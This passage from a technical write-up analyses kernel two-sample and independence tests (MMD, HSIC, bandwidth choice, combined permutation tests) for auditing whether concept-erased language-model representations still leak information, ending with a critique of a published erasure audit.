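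Reddi and colleagues don't say how many vectors an auditor would need, but we can calculate it. Let $V$ be the mean square of the centred kernel $k(Z,Z')-\mu_0(Z)-\mu_0(Z')+\mathbb{E}\,k(Z,Z')$ for two independent class-0 vectors. If both classes follow the class-0 distribution, the unbiased estimate of squared MMD from $n$ vectors per class has a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{8V}/n$, where

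$$V=\Big(1+\tfrac8{\gamma^2}\Big)^{-\frac d2}-2\Big(1+\tfrac2{\gamma^2}\Big)^{-d}\Big(\tfrac{\gamma^2+6}{\gamma^2+2}\Big)^{-\frac d2}+\Big(1+\tfrac4{\gamma^2}\Big)^{-d}.$$

At $d=768$ and $\gamma^2=1536$, $V$ is about 0.000176, so the standard deviation is $0.0375/n$. For 80% power at level 0.05, squared MMD must be $1.645+0.842$, or about 2.49, standard deviations above zero. Hence

$$n\approx\frac{2.49\times0.0375}{0.0000042}\approx22{,}000\text{ per class}.$$

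With 1,000 vectors per class, the power is only about 6%, barely above the level.

This calculation assumes that the estimate is normally distributed and has the same variance whether or not the classes differ. Both assumptions are reasonable here. Gao and Shao (2021) prove in *Two Sample Testing in High Dimension via Maximum Mean Discrepancy* that a standardised MMD becomes normal as the dimension and sample size grow together, and the class difference adds only a few percent to the estimate's variance when $n$ is 22,000. Neither assumption would be safe at $d=10$.

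The rule $|z_1|>1.36$ needs only about 60 test vectors in total for the same power. The comparison is unequal because someone must first find the rule, but it shows that the information is present and that MMD uses it very inefficiently.

If the classes instead had the same variances but their means differed by 1 in one coordinate, the best accuracy would be 69%, close to the 66% of the variance example. Squared MMD would be about 0.00048, and about 200 vectors per class would be enough. This is because nearly all of $V$ comes from the part of the kernel that compares class means, so MMD in high dimensions behaves much like a test of means with slight sensitivity to other differences. The required sample size grows roughly like $\sqrt d$ for the mean shift and like $d^{3/2}$ for the change in variance. At $d=100$, detecting the change in variance takes roughly 1,200 vectors per class.

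This is a particular problem for audits of erasure, because a linear eraser removes differences in means, which are the differences that MMD detects with the fewest vectors.

### What kernel tests detect as the dimension grows

A Gaussian kernel test depends only on the Euclidean distances between vectors, and in high dimensions these distances become nearly constant. Banerjee and Ghosh (2022) give the limits in *On High Dimensional Behaviour of Some Two-Sample Tests Based on Ball Divergence*, assuming that the coordinates have bounded fourth moments and are not too strongly dependent. Let $\sigma_0^2$ and $\sigma_1^2$ be the average variance per coordinate in each class, and $\nu^2$ the average squared difference in means. As the dimension $d$ grows, distances divided by $\sqrt d$ tend to $\sigma_0\sqrt2$ within class 0, $\sigma_1\sqrt2$ within class 1, and $\sqrt{\sigma_0^2+\sigma_1^2+\nu^2}$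 between the classes. If the classes have equal means and equal total variance, all three limits are the same.

The consequences for power are severe when the sample size stays fixed. Chakraborty and Zhang (2019), in *A New Framework for Distance and Kernel-based Metrics in High Dimensions*, show that energy distance, which uses plain Euclidean distances in place of a kernel, then detects only differences in means and in total variance. Zhu and Shao (2019), in *Interpoint Distance Based Two Sample Tests in High Dimension*, prove similar results for permutation tests, including MMD with Gaussian and Laplace kernels. At a fixed sample size, power falls to the level or below if three quantities grow slowly enough:

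- the sum of squared differences in means, relative to $\sqrt d$
- the difference in total variance, relative to $\sqrt d$
- the sum of squared differences between the covariance matrices, relative to $d$

In the variance example these quantities are 0, 3 and 9 at every $d$, so the theorem applies.

A test can have low power even when the leak is large. In one of Banerjee and Ghosh's simulations, one class has variance 1 in the first half of its coordinates and 2 in the second half, and the other class has the reverse. Their own test, which ranks Euclidean distances, performed poorly with 50 vectors per class and up to 1,024 coordinates. Yet at $d=1024$, comparing the sum of squares in the two halves of a vector would classify practically every vector correctly.

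MMD does no better here. Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Kernel Two-Sample Tests in High Dimension*, give the leading term of squared MMD for classes with equal means and equal total variance. For a Gaussian kernel with $\gamma^2$ equal to the average squared distance, it is

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2\approx\frac{2}{e\,\gamma^4}\,\|\Sigma_0-\Sigma_1\|_F^2,$$

where $\Sigma_0$ and $\Sigma_1$ are the covariance matrices and $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of squared entries. In this simulation that comes to about 0.00008, while the noise with 50 vectors per class is about 0.00065. The power would be about 6% against a leak that allows almost perfect classification.

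More data helps, and Yan and Zhang work out how much more. They let the total sample size $N$ and the dimension grow together, with a bandwidth of order $\sqrt d$:

| Sample size grows more slowly than | Differences that MMD mainly detects | This power of $d$ at $d=768$ |
|---|---|---|
| $d^{1/2}$ | means and total variance | 28 |
| $d^{3/2}$ | means and covariances | 21,000 |
| $d^{7/2}$ | the first four moments | 13 billion |

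The last column shows only orders of magnitude because the theory leaves out constants, and a large enough difference can be detected with a smaller sample. The middle row still matters for any eraser that equalises covariances as well as means. Such an eraser leaves only a difference in shape, and under the paper's conditions the sample size must grow at least as fast as $d^{3/2}$ for the test to have any power against it.

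A similar result holds for independence tests between two long vectors. *Distance-based and RKHS-based Dependence Metrics in High Dimension* (Zhu, Yao and colleagues, 2019) shows that sample HSIC is then roughly proportional to the sum of squared covariances between the coordinates of one vector and those of the other, so it captures only linear dependence. This would affect an auditor whose concept is itself an embedding with hundreds of coordinates. The result doesn't apply directly to a binary label, because the theorem needs both dimensions to grow.

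All these theorems assume some form of weak dependence among the coordinates. Yan and Zhang's conditions, for example, exclude data in which all coordinates share a strong common factor. If a few such factors account for most of the variation in Z, the problem may be much easier than its dimension of 768 suggests.

### When the vectors lie near a low-dimensional surface

*Kernel Two-Sample Tests for Manifold Data* (Cheng and Xie, 2021) studies data that lie on a smooth $r$-dimensional surface inside a space of much higher dimension. For example, if we rotate a 1,600-pixel picture of a digit, the rotation angle alone determines every pixel, so the rotated pictures form a curve and $r=1$.

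Up to a constant, their theorem guarantees power with a suitably small bandwidth once

$$n\gtrsim\Delta^{-(2+r/(2\beta))},$$

where $\Delta$ is the squared difference between the two densities, integrated over the surface, and $\beta$ measures the smoothness of the densities, up to a maximum of 2. The number of coordinates doesn't appear. For $\beta=2$, halving $\Delta$ multiplies the required sample by about 5 on a curve and by about 23 on a ten-dimensional surface. If the vectors filled all 768 dimensions, the factor would be $2^{194}$. The condition is sufficient and may not be necessary, since Cheng and Xie expect the full MMD statistic to do better than their bound.

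They tested the idea with two sets of rotated images of the digit 8, which differed only in how often each angle occurred. Power stayed roughly constant as the images grew from 100 to 1,600 pixels. Adding moderate noise to every pixel made little difference except at the smallest bandwidth. In theory, the noise in each of the $m$ coordinates must stay below about $\gamma/\sqrt m$, so that the total length of the noise vector is at most comparable to the bandwidth $\gamma$. The variance example far exceeds this limit because 767 of its coordinates are full-strength noise.

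Classifiers can benefit from the same structure. *A Manifold Two-Sample Test Study* (2022) describes results by Cheng and Cloninger in which the neural network's size and the amount of training data depend only on the surface's dimension.

Cheng and Xie give features from deep networks as a natural example of such data, though their experiments use only images of digits. Even if erased representations lie near a surface, that helps only when the leak lies along it. Suppose ten of the 768 coordinates have standard deviation 1, the other 758 have standard deviation 0.01, and one coordinate doubles its standard deviation in class 1. The best possible accuracy is 66% whichever coordinate it is. If it is one of the ten, the problem is almost the same as the variance example with $d=10$, and around 100 vectors per class should be enough. If it is one of the 758, the same approximation gives about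 three billion vectors per class.

An eraser could easily produce the second situation by shrinking a direction without removing the information in it. Rescaling every coordinate to unit variance over both classes before the test would reduce the requirement to about 140,000. That is still more than the 22,000 of the variance example, because the leaking coordinate would have variances of 0.4 and 1.6 in the two classes instead of 1 and 4. Rescaling would also amplify the other 757 small coordinates, which may contain nothing of interest.

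### Reducing the dimension first

If most coordinates contribute only noise, testing fewer of them or replacing the vector with a few summaries can increase power, depending on how well the summaries match the leak. The table gives the approximate number of vectors per class needed for 80% power at level 0.05 in the variance example with $d=768$. In the last column, a rotation has spread the leaking direction evenly over all the coordinates.

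| Comparison between classes | Leak in one coordinate | Leak spread by rotation |
|---|---|---|
| MMD on the full vectors | 22,000 | 22,000 |
| Average squared length of the vectors | 2,700 | 2,700 |
| Largest difference in a coordinate's variance | 50 | more than 300,000 |

The last row uses a threshold of 0.05/768 for each coordinate. Testing coordinates separately is very effective when the leak is confined to one coordinate but has almost no power otherwise. Rotation doesn't affect the first two rows because it leaves distances and lengths unchanged. Comparing average lengths takes far fewer vectors than MMD because it ignores the noise in the class means, but it would miss any leak that leaves total variance unchanged.

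A test can keep its power in high dimensions when the dependence involves only a few coordinates. In simulations from *High-Dimensional Independence Testing and Maximum Marginal Correlation* (Shen, 2020), a variable depended on only five coordinates of a vector, linearly in one design and nonlinearly in others. Shen used 100 observations and added irrelevant coordinates, up to a total of 1,000 in the linear design. A test based on the largest coordinate-wise distance correlation kept almost perfect power, while the ordinary full-vector test and a test based on the average over coordinates soon lost power.

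Testing coordinates in groups can help detect leaks that involve several coordinates jointly. Chakraborty and Zhang build a distance from groups of coordinates that can detect any difference within a group, even in high dimensions. An auditor can also compute MMD in separate blocks and take the largest value. When the blocks are correlated, a joint test of that maximum is more suitable than separate corrected tests, as it is with several layers. In one simulation in *Approximation Theorems for High-Dimensional Canonical U-Statistics* (2026), with strongly correlated, heavy-tailed data and a small shift in one coordinate, the joint test had 31% power, against 19% for a Bonferroni correction, which divides the level by the number of blocks. All these methods still depend on the coordinate axes, and neither a neural network nor an eraser necessarily aligns a leak with them.

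Principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variance, doesn't depend on the choice of axes. It works well in the variance example because the leaking direction has variance 2.5, pooled over both classes, while every other direction has variance 1. The first component computed from a few thousand vectors would therefore lie mostly along the leaking direction, with or without the rotation. But if the leak is in one of the 758 nearly constant coordinates, keeping only the top ten components would discard the leak.

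Random projections don't favor high-variance directions in this way, but they lose most of a leak concentrated in one direction. Ten random directions out of 768 retain on average 1.3% of the leaking direction's squared length. The variance in class 1 then rises by only about 4% along the affected direction, and the best possible accuracy drops from 66% to about 50.5%. *An Efficient and Distribution-Free Two-Sample Test Based on Energy Statistics* (2017) reports a milder version of this loss when the means differ in only one coordinate. *A More Powerful Two-Sample Test in High Dimensions using Random Projection* (2011) finds that random projection gains power in tests of means when the variables are correlated or when a few of them hold most of the variance, but a linear eraser has already removed differences in means.

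Dropping coordinates to reduce dimension can completely hide a leak. *Bellman Contraction under MMD* (2026) includes a simulation in which two distributions with the same mean occupy alternate corners of a cube, like the squares of a checkerboard. With 100 points per sample, none of the kernels tried could detect the difference by dimension 16, where each distribution is spread over 32,768 corners. Removing any one coordinate would make the two distributions identical.

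Reducing the dimension of Z doesn't affect the test's level, provided that the auditor chooses the reduction without using the test labels. The auditor can use principal components of the pooled test vectors, for example, or directions learned from labels on a separate split. A rejection after reduction is also evidence that the full Z depends on the concept, but a non-rejection applies only to the part of Z that the auditor kept.

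## Choosing the kernel

The variance example needs 22,000 vectors per class with the median heuristic's bandwidth, but only about 2,100 with the best Gaussian bandwidth. An auditor can't calculate the best bandwidth in advance because it depends on the leak. Trying several bandwidths and keeping the best result makes the test reject too often.

### What the bandwidth does

The table shows the same approximation for other bandwidths, with $d=768$ and 80% power at level 0.05. In the last column, the classes have equal variances and means that differ by 1 in one coordinate.

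| $\gamma^2$ | Vectors per class, variance example | Vectors per class, mean shift |
|---|---|---|
| 15,360 | 220,000 | 195 |
| 1,536 (median heuristic) | 22,000 | 195 |
| 200 | 3,400 | 210 |
| 100 | 2,200 | 250 |
| 50 | 2,400 | 470 |
| 20 | 57,000 | 19,000 |
| 10 | 1.5 billion | 640 million |

When $\gamma$ is large, the Gaussian kernel is close to $1-\|x-y\|^2/\gamma^2$. Putting this into the formula for squared MMD leaves

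$$\mathrm{MMD}^2\approx\frac{2}{\gamma^2}\,\|\delta\|^2,$$

where $\delta$ is the difference between the class means. The test is then almost purely a test of means. If a linear eraser has made the means equal, this term vanishes and the remaining signal is of order $1/\gamma^4$. The noise still shrinks only like $1/\gamma^2$, so a tenfold increase in $\gamma^2$ multiplies the required sample by ten.

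When $\gamma$ is small, the similarity between any two different vectors is close to zero. Two class-0 vectors are typically a squared distance of 1,536 apart, so at $\gamma^2=10$ their similarity is $e^{-153.6}$, or about $2\times10^{-67}$. Single-precision arithmetic rounds that to zero. The Gram matrix then becomes the identity and the biased estimate of squared MMD equals $1/n_0+1/n_1$ for every labeling, so the p-value is 1 regardless of the data. Double precision can represent these small values, but a few unusually close pairs then determine the result.

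Papers also write the kernel in different ways. If the kernel is $\exp(-\|x-y\|^2/2\sigma^2)$ and $\sigma$ is the median distance, then $\gamma^2$ is twice the median squared distance. With this version of the rule, the variance example needs about 45,000 vectors per class instead of 22,000. A paper that reports only "the median heuristic" therefore leaves $\gamma^2$ ambiguous by a factor of two.

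### Where the median heuristic works

The median heuristic uses no concept labels, so an auditor can compute it on the test vectors without affecting the test's level. It adjusts to the scale of the data and avoids the narrow bandwidths that perform so badly in the table. It also works well for detecting a difference in means. Reddi and colleagues set $\gamma=d^\alpha$ for a range of $\alpha$ and found that, for normal distributions with different means, the median heuristic's $\gamma\approx\sqrt d$ gave the highest power.

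It did badly in their experiment with Laplace distributions and a Laplace kernel, where $\gamma=d$ and $\gamma=d^2$ both had more power. For a mean difference $\mu$ and scale $\sigma$, they derive

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2\approx\frac{\|\mu\|^2}{2\sigma\gamma\,(1+\sigma/\gamma)^d}.$$

With 100 coordinates, the last factor in the denominator is about 14,000 at $\gamma=10\sigma$, the order of magnitude that the heuristic gives, but only 2.7 at $\gamma=100\sigma$. This difference may be partly due to a mismatch between distances. The derivation uses a kernel that sums absolute coordinate differences, while $\sqrt d$ is the order of the Euclidean distance. The median of the summed differences would be of order $d$, which is about the value that the formula favours. An auditor who uses a Laplace kernel should take the median of the distance that the kernel uses.

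The size of squared MMD is the wrong criterion for choosing a bandwidth, although their appendix uses it to call the median heuristic optimal for the variance example. When $\gamma^2$ drops from 1,536 to 200, squared MMD falls by a factor of 14, but its standard deviation under independence falls by a factor of 92, so the test gains power. At the value that maximises squared MMD, about 764, the test needs 11,000 vectors per class, five times as many as at the best bandwidth.

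The median heuristic can also fail on two-dimensional data. In Blob, a standard benchmark, both distributions consist of nine clusters with the same centres, and only the clusters' shapes differ. The median distance reflects the spacing between clusters, so a kernel with that bandwidth blurs their shapes. English, Fukumizu and Suzuki (2026), in *Two-Sample Testing via Generative Processes*, report that with 90 to 360 vectors per class, MMD with a median bandwidth rejected at most 8% of the time at level 0.05. Tests with other bandwidths detected the difference easily. Linear erasure removes mean shifts, which suit the median heuristic best, and the leaks it leaves are more like Blob.

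### Choosing a kernel on separate data

The most direct remedy is to choose the kernel on one part of the data and test on the rest. The usual criterion is to maximize the estimated squared MMD divided by its estimated standard deviation, because power depends on the size of the signal relative to the noise. When the leak is weak, most of this noise is also present under independence, so the standard deviation of the statistic over shuffled labels is a reasonable estimate of it.

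In the variance example, suppose the auditor sets aside 2,100 vectors per class to choose the kernel. The ratio averages about 2.5 at $\gamma^2=75$ and 0.2 at the median bandwidth, with chance variation of about 1 in each, so the auditor will usually, but not always, prefer the narrower kernel. Even if the choice is right, the test needs another 2,100 vectors per class, for a total of 4,200, which is still far fewer than 22,000. For the mean shift, splitting roughly doubles the number of vectors needed, from 195 to 390, because the median bandwidth was already good.

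The results of English and colleagues on Blob show the same drawback. Power was 0.56 with 360 vectors per class, half of them used to choose a Gaussian bandwidth. It was 0.51 with 180 vectors per class for the test and another 180 supplied only for choosing the bandwidth. The difference is within simulation error. The selection data must also be separate from the eraser's fitting sample.

With a separate split, the auditor can also learn more than a bandwidth. A Gaussian kernel treats all directions alike, which is why 767 uninformative coordinates do so much damage. Liu and colleagues proposed deep kernels in 2020, which compare the outputs of a neural network $\phi$:

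$$k(x,y)=\big[(1-\epsilon)\,\kappa(\phi(x),\phi(y))+\epsilon\big]\,q(x,y).$$

Here $\kappa$ and $q$ are Gaussian kernels, and the small positive constant $\epsilon$ keeps the whole kernel characteristic even if the network discards information. Training adjusts the network and bandwidths to maximise the signal-to-noise ratio, and an ordinary permutation test then uses the fixed kernel on the other split. In the variance example, a network that learned to output $z_1$ would remove almost all of the noise. The drawbacks are that the method needs a data split and a training run, and that the network may learn nothing from a small sample.

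A classifier test is a special case of an MMD test. Let $f(z)$ be 1 where a trained classifier predicts class 1 and 0 elsewhere, and use the kernel $k(x,y)=f(x)f(y)$. MMD is then the absolute difference between the rates at which the classifier predicts class 1 in the two classes. This equals $|A_0+A_1-1|$, where $A_0$ and $A_1$ are the classifier's accuracies on classes 0 and 1. A deep kernel is more flexible because it compares whole distributions of learned features rather than a single yes-or-no prediction.

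*Learning Representations for Independence Testing* extends deep kernels to HSIC, so they can be used with concepts that have many values or a continuous scale. It also builds tests from neural estimates of mutual information and shows that learning such an estimate is closely related to learning an HSIC kernel. Both kinds of test use a representation learned to maximise estimated power instead of the statistic itself. All the tests control the level exactly, and the HSIC tests optimised for power generally did better on the harder problems.

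### Combining bandwidths without splitting

Running the test at ten bandwidths and reporting the smallest p-value avoids giving up half the data, but it raises the chance of a false rejection, as testing several layers does. The correlation between neighbouring bandwidths reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. For example, if two normal test statistics have a correlation of 0.5 and each is tested at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false rejection is about 9%.

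The level breaks because the real labels get ten chances to look unusual and each set of shuffled labels gets only one. The solution, as in the joint test of several layers, is to give every labeling the same ten chances:

1. Compute the squared distances once, and from them a kernel matrix for each bandwidth.
2. Compute the statistic for the real labels and for $B$ shuffles, using the same shuffles at every bandwidth.
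3. At each bandwidth, rank the $B+1$ labelings from the largest statistic to the smallest.
4. Give each labeling its best rank over all the bandwidths.
5. Report the share of labelings, counting the real one, whose best rank is at least as good as that of the real labels.

Suppose there are five bandwidths and 999 shuffles, and the real labels rank third at one bandwidth and lower at the others. At most 15 labelings can rank third or better at one or more bandwidths, so the p-value is at most 0.015. If the labelings rank similarly across bandwidths, the p-value will be closer to 0.003. The level is exact, as in any permutation test.

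Two published tests combine statistics from several kernels. MMDAgg, by Schrab and colleagues, rejects if any kernel's statistic exceeds its threshold, and sets the thresholds jointly using data simulated under independence. MMD-FUSE, by Biggs and colleagues, puts the statistics on a common scale and takes their soft maximum, an average dominated by the largest values. HSICAgg applies the MMDAgg approach to HSIC. For a binary concept, HSICAgg adds nothing to MMDAgg, because HSIC and MMD give the same ranks.

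The statistics need a common scale because simply adding the kernels works badly. In the training loss of their eraser LEOPARD, Saillenfest and Lemberger add five Gaussian kernels whose widths run from one eighth to twice a typical distance between vectors. In the variance example, these have $\gamma^2$ from 48 to about 12,300 and come close to the best bandwidth. A test with the summed kernel would still need about 21,000 vectors per class, because the wide kernels have much larger values and their noise hides the signal from the narrow ones. Ranks avoid this because each bandwidth counts equally, whatever the scale of its statistic.

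The cost of combining is modest. Take eight bandwidths, with $\gamma^2$ at 2, 1, 1/2 and so on down to 1/64 of the median squared distance. Even a Bonferroni correction, which the joint test should match or beat, would need only about 34% more vectors than a test at the best of the eight:

| Method | Variance example | Mean shift |
|---|---|---|
| Median bandwidth only | 22,000 | 195 |
| Best bandwidth, chosen on a separate half | 4,200 | 390 |
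| Eight bandwidths combined | 2,900 | 260 |

The range of bandwidths has to be wide. In this example, 90% of the squared distances lie within about 8% of their average, but the best $\gamma^2$ is one twentieth of that average, so a grid based on the spread of the observed distances would miss it.

### How the tests compare

English and colleagues also compared these methods, with 1,000 repetitions at level 0.05. The table gives rejection rates on Blob with 270 vectors per class and on small images of handwritten digits with 200 per class. The digits problem has five versions of increasing difficulty, and the table uses the third.

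| Test | Blob | Digits |
|---|---|---|
| MMD, median bandwidth | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| MMD, bandwidth chosen on half the data | 0.39 | 0.09 |
| MMD, bandwidth chosen on extra data | 0.85 | 0.16 |
| Random forest classifier | 0.34 | 0.43 |
| AutoTST (automated choice of classifier) | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| MMDAgg | 0.77 | 0.59 |
| MMD-FUSE | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| English and colleagues' test | 0.93 | 0.77 |

The MMD rows use a Gaussian kernel, and the two classifier tests train on half the data. In both columns, combining kernels works better than using half the data to choose one. On the digits, it also works better than choosing a bandwidth with 200 extra images per class, so having less data left for testing can't be the only reason. The classifier tests do worse than the split MMD test on Blob but much better on the digits, which is a good reason not to rely on one kind of test.

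The winning test pairs every vector in class 0 with every vector in class 1 and mixes each pair in unequal proportions, say three quarters of one and one quarter of the other, with random noise added. It then makes a second set of mixtures with the proportions reversed. If the two classes have the same distribution, so do the two sets of mixtures, so the test measures the difference between the sets and uses permutation to judge its significance. It combines results from several noise levels by rank and needs no training or data splitting.

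These results are impressive, but they come from the test's own developers, who compared it with no deep kernels, used only two low-dimensional benchmarks and left higher dimensions to future work. Their proof that the test achieves the best possible detection rate requires the difference between the densities to have smoothness above $3d/4$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions. For BERT's 768 dimensions, that means smoothness above 576. The statistic also has no closed form, so it has to be approximated by simulation, which multiplies the computation. For erased representations, the test is promising as an extra check but not as the default.

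A test can vary the measure of difference as well as the bandwidth. Ribero, Schrab and Gretton (2026), in *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests*, use kernels to estimate the ratio of the two classes' densities on one part of the data, then use that ratio to estimate a divergence on the rest. One of their divergences, the hockey-stick divergence, counts only regions where one class's density is at least a chosen multiple of the other's. This suits a leak that affects a few vectors strongly, like the 1% cluster that a random forest found only with an unusual cutoff. No single divergence was best in every experiment, but at least one usually did well, so they also combine them into one test, f-Agg.

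*A Semi-Supervised Kernel Two-Sample Test* (Lee, Shekhar and Kim, 2026) describes a way to gain power from extra cases where a related variable is known but the vector of interest is missing. This would rarely help here, because anyone who has the texts and the model can compute the missing vectors.

### When the eraser was trained against a kernel

Some erasers minimise the same statistics that an auditor would compute. Obliviator, by Akbari and colleagues, trains a small network to reduce HSIC between the network's output and the concept, while other HSIC terms preserve useful information. It sets the bandwidth with the median heuristic and approximates the kernel with random features. LEOPARD learns a projection that minimises MMD between the classes. An auditor who tests these erasers with the kernel used in training mainly learns whether training succeeded on that kernel and carried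 over to new vectors.

*Kernelized Concept Erasure* shows how poorly protection can transfer. The researchers labelled words as male-biased or female-biased and represented them with GloVe, an older system that gives each word one fixed vector. Before erasure, classifiers with every kernel tested predicted the label correctly more than 99% of the time. The researchers then mapped the vectors into a kernel's feature space, removed the direction that best predicted gender, and trained a network to map the result back to ordinary vectors.

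When the attacker used the same kernel with the same settings, average accuracy fell to between 49% and 75%, depending on the kernel. Against other attackers, the protection mostly disappeared:

- A polynomial kernel recovered gender 98% of the time, even after erasure with a polynomial kernel that had different settings.
- Gaussian kernels reached 93% to 96%, and Laplace kernels 89% to 94%.
- A neural network with one hidden layer reached 97% after every version of the erasure.

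Erasing with a combination of kernels gave no better protection. In *Adversarial Concept Erasure in Kernel Space*, Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022) conclude that no single kernel space holds all the information about gender.

This is consistent with the guarantee for characteristic kernels, which applies only when the population MMD is exactly zero. Erasers only make the statistic small, and two distributions with a small MMD under one kernel can have a large MMD under another.

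An invented example with one coordinate shows how much the bandwidth $\gamma$ matters. Let $\varphi$ be the standard normal density, and let the two classes have densities $\varphi(z)(1+\cos10z)$ and $\varphi(z)(1-\cos10z)$. Each class then occupies narrow stripes, with the other class in the gaps. The best classifier is right 82% of the time. With $\gamma^2=4$, the kernel averages over the stripes and squared MMD is about $3\times10^{-22}$, so a training loss with this kernel would be close to zero despite the leak. With $\gamma^2=0.02$, squared MMD is 0.086, and a few dozen vectors per class would usually be enough to detect the leak.

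In high dimensions, each bandwidth covers an even narrower range of patterns. Squared MMD averages the squared difference between the classes over random waves. For a Gaussian kernel in 768 dimensions, nearly all the wave vectors have a length within a few percent of $\sqrt{2d/\gamma^2}$, which is 1 at $\gamma^2=1536$ and about 4.5 at $\gamma^2=75$. Classes that nearly match at one of these bandwidths can therefore still differ at the other.

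Akbari and colleagues saw a similar effect when they trained a deeper network in a single step, without Obliviator's gradual refinement. Neural-network probes performed at chance on its output, but a support vector machine with a narrow Gaussian kernel, equivalent to $\gamma^2=0.1$, still recovered the concept about 80% of the time. After the researchers reduced the output's dimension, the neural networks did about as well as the support vector machine had, so the information had been in the original output too. Akbari and colleagues also warn that too much initial training can make a representation too irregular for smooth functions to constrain.

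In the Obliviator paper, the full version of the method did much better against the probes, and its results changed little over a broad range of training bandwidths. The paper attributes this success to minimising HSIC, which is zero only under independence. That is a sound reason to train with HSIC, but a low HSIC value at the training bandwidth still isn't strong evidence of independence. Because Obliviator trains with random features, an auditor should also draw new ones or use the exact kernel.

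Saillenfest and Lemberger found that LEOPARD could leave a strong linear signal when it only minimised MMD, so they added a version that applies LEACE first. On the biographies, the original version kept 10 dimensions and still allowed 58.8% accuracy on gender, while the version with LEACE kept 50 and allowed 54.1%. They also found that using one kernel instead of five gave results of similar size. This would be expected if the widest kernels dominate the sum, though LEOPARD's projections have far fewer dimensions than the variance example. A test should therefore include kernels both wider and narrower than those in the training loss.

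### A recommended default

For a binary concept, a sensible default is a permutation test that computes Gaussian MMD at each of the eight bandwidths above and combines the results by their best rank, with at least 999 shuffles. This test uses all the test vectors and keeps the level exact. It loses little power when the leak is a mean shift, and it avoids the worst failures of the median bandwidth. For a concept with many values, HSIC can replace MMD, with the same bandwidth grid.

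The auditor should use double precision and set the diagonal of each kernel matrix to zero. Zeroing the diagonal changes every labeling's statistic by the same amount and keeps rounding from hiding the small entries. If the eraser was trained with HSIC or MMD, the grid should extend at least two steps below the narrowest training bandwidth. The auditor should fix the grid before seeing any results, because adding bandwidths until one rejects raises the false positive rate.

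Gaussian kernels can't learn which directions matter, whatever their bandwidths, so the auditor should add one test trained on a separate split of the data, using either a deep kernel or the probe that did best in cross-validation. Running the combined MMD test and the trained test at level 0.025 each keeps the overall false rejection rate at 5% or less. With only a few hundred vectors, the combined MMD test is likely to be more useful, because a network has too little data to learn from. With tens of thousands, as in the biographies, splitting the data does little harm, and the trained test may find a leak that the Gaussian kernels would need millions of vectors to detect.

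## Reading a published test of erased language-model representations

In October 2026, Simai and colleagues reported a permutation test of independence on vectors from their own eraser. They also trained several probes on those vectors. On one dataset a probe detected a leak that the test missed at small sample sizes, and on the other the test detected a leak that the probes missed.

### The eraser and the test

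The eraser is a small neural network, the encoder, that turns a 768-coordinate BERT vector into a code Z with 512 coordinates. A second network, the decoder, tries to rebuild the original vector from Z and the concept label. Because the decoder gets the label separately, Z can drop the concept without making the rebuilding harder. Training minimises

$$\text{reconstruction error}+\lambda\,\widehat{\mathrm{HSIC}}(Z,C),$$

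usually with $\lambda=5$. The HSIC term uses a Gaussian kernel with a median-heuristic bandwidth.

The researchers prove that if the rebuilding is perfect and Z is exactly independent of C, then Z keeps as much information about X as any independent representation could. They say that training may not reach these conditions, so Z's independence must be checked on data.

They checked it on held-out tweets from two collections, DIAL-MENTION and DIAL-SENTIMENT, where the concept is dialect. The statistic was HSIC with the exact Gram matrix, a Gaussian kernel on Z and a one-hot kernel on C. Each test used 500 shuffles and a significance level of 0.05. For each of three sample sizes, they ran the test on 20 subsamples that shared no tweets. The last column below adds exact 95% binomial intervals for the true rejection rate.

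| Representation | Tweets per test | Rejections | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erased, DIAL-MENTION | 1,000 | 0 of 20 | 0–17% |
| | 2,000 | 4 of 20 | 6–44% |
| | 5,000 | 13 of 20 | 41–85% |
| Erased, DIAL-SENTIMENT | 1,000 | 0 of 20 | 0–17% |
| | 2,000 | 4 of 20 | 6–44% |
| | 5,000 | 10 of 20 | 27–73% |
| Unerased BERT, each collection | every size | 20 of 20 | 83–100% |

The intervals are wide because there were only 20 repetitions. Even if the true rejection rate were 16.8%, the upper end of the first interval, there would be a 2.5% chance that none of the 20 tests rejected. The unerased vectors serve as a positive control, showing that the procedure can detect dialect when it is present. But dialect is so easy to detect before erasure that this control provides little evidence that the procedure would detect a small amount of dialect information left after erasure.

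### What the rejections show

If Z and dialect were independent, each test would reject with probability 5%. The probability of ten or more rejections in 20 would then be about $1.1\times10^{-8}$, and that of 13 or more about $7\times10^{-13}$. So Z still depends on the dialect label in both collections.

Independence is a property of the population and doesn't change with the number of tweets in a test. The same eraser produced the vectors at every sample size, so the 20 tests at 1,000 tweets failed to reject independence because they had too little power. A paper that ran only those tests could have reported that none of the 20 detected dependence, and many readers would have found that convincing.

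A rough calculation shows how little those tests could see. When a leak is weak, the noise in HSIC shrinks like $1/n$, so the signal, measured in standard deviations of the noise, grows in proportion to $n$. Power is then about $\Phi(-1.645+an)$ for some constant $a$. Thirteen rejections in 20 at $n=5{,}000$ correspond to a signal of about 2.03 standard deviations. The formula then gives:

| Tweets per test | Signal | Predicted power | Observed on DIAL-MENTION |
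|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.41 | 11% | 0% |
| 2,000 | 0.81 | 20% | 20% |
| 5,000 | 2.03 | 65% (fitted) | 65% |
| 10,000 | 4.06 | 99% | |

With 11% power, all 20 tests would fail to reject about one time in ten, so zero rejections is unsurprising. The same calculation for DIAL-SENTIMENT gives 9% power at 1,000 tweets and 95% at 10,000.

Counting rejections also wastes data. The 20 small tests used 20,000 tweets in total, and by the same formula a single test on all 20,000 would have had a signal of about eight standard deviations. Splitting the data works well for showing how power grows with sample size, which is why Simai and colleagues did it. Someone who only wants to know whether any dependence remains should run one test on all the data. At least 100,000 held-out tweets were available here, since the subsamples of 5,000 don't overlap.

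The researchers don't describe grouping tweets by author, and without this grouping a permutation test can reject too often. The problem could also make rejections more frequent as $n$ grows, because larger subsamples contain more tweets per author. Repeating the test with one tweet per author would show whether this explains the rejections.

### How large is the remaining dependence?

Simai and colleagues say the remaining dependence "takes thousands of samples to detect". That is accurate for their test, but it doesn't limit an attacker, who can apply a good rule, once learned, to a single tweet. In the variance example with 768 coordinates, HSIC with a median bandwidth needs about 44,000 vectors in total for 80% power, yet the best classifier is right 66% of the time. By the formula above, detecting the DIAL-MENTION leak takes only about 6,100.

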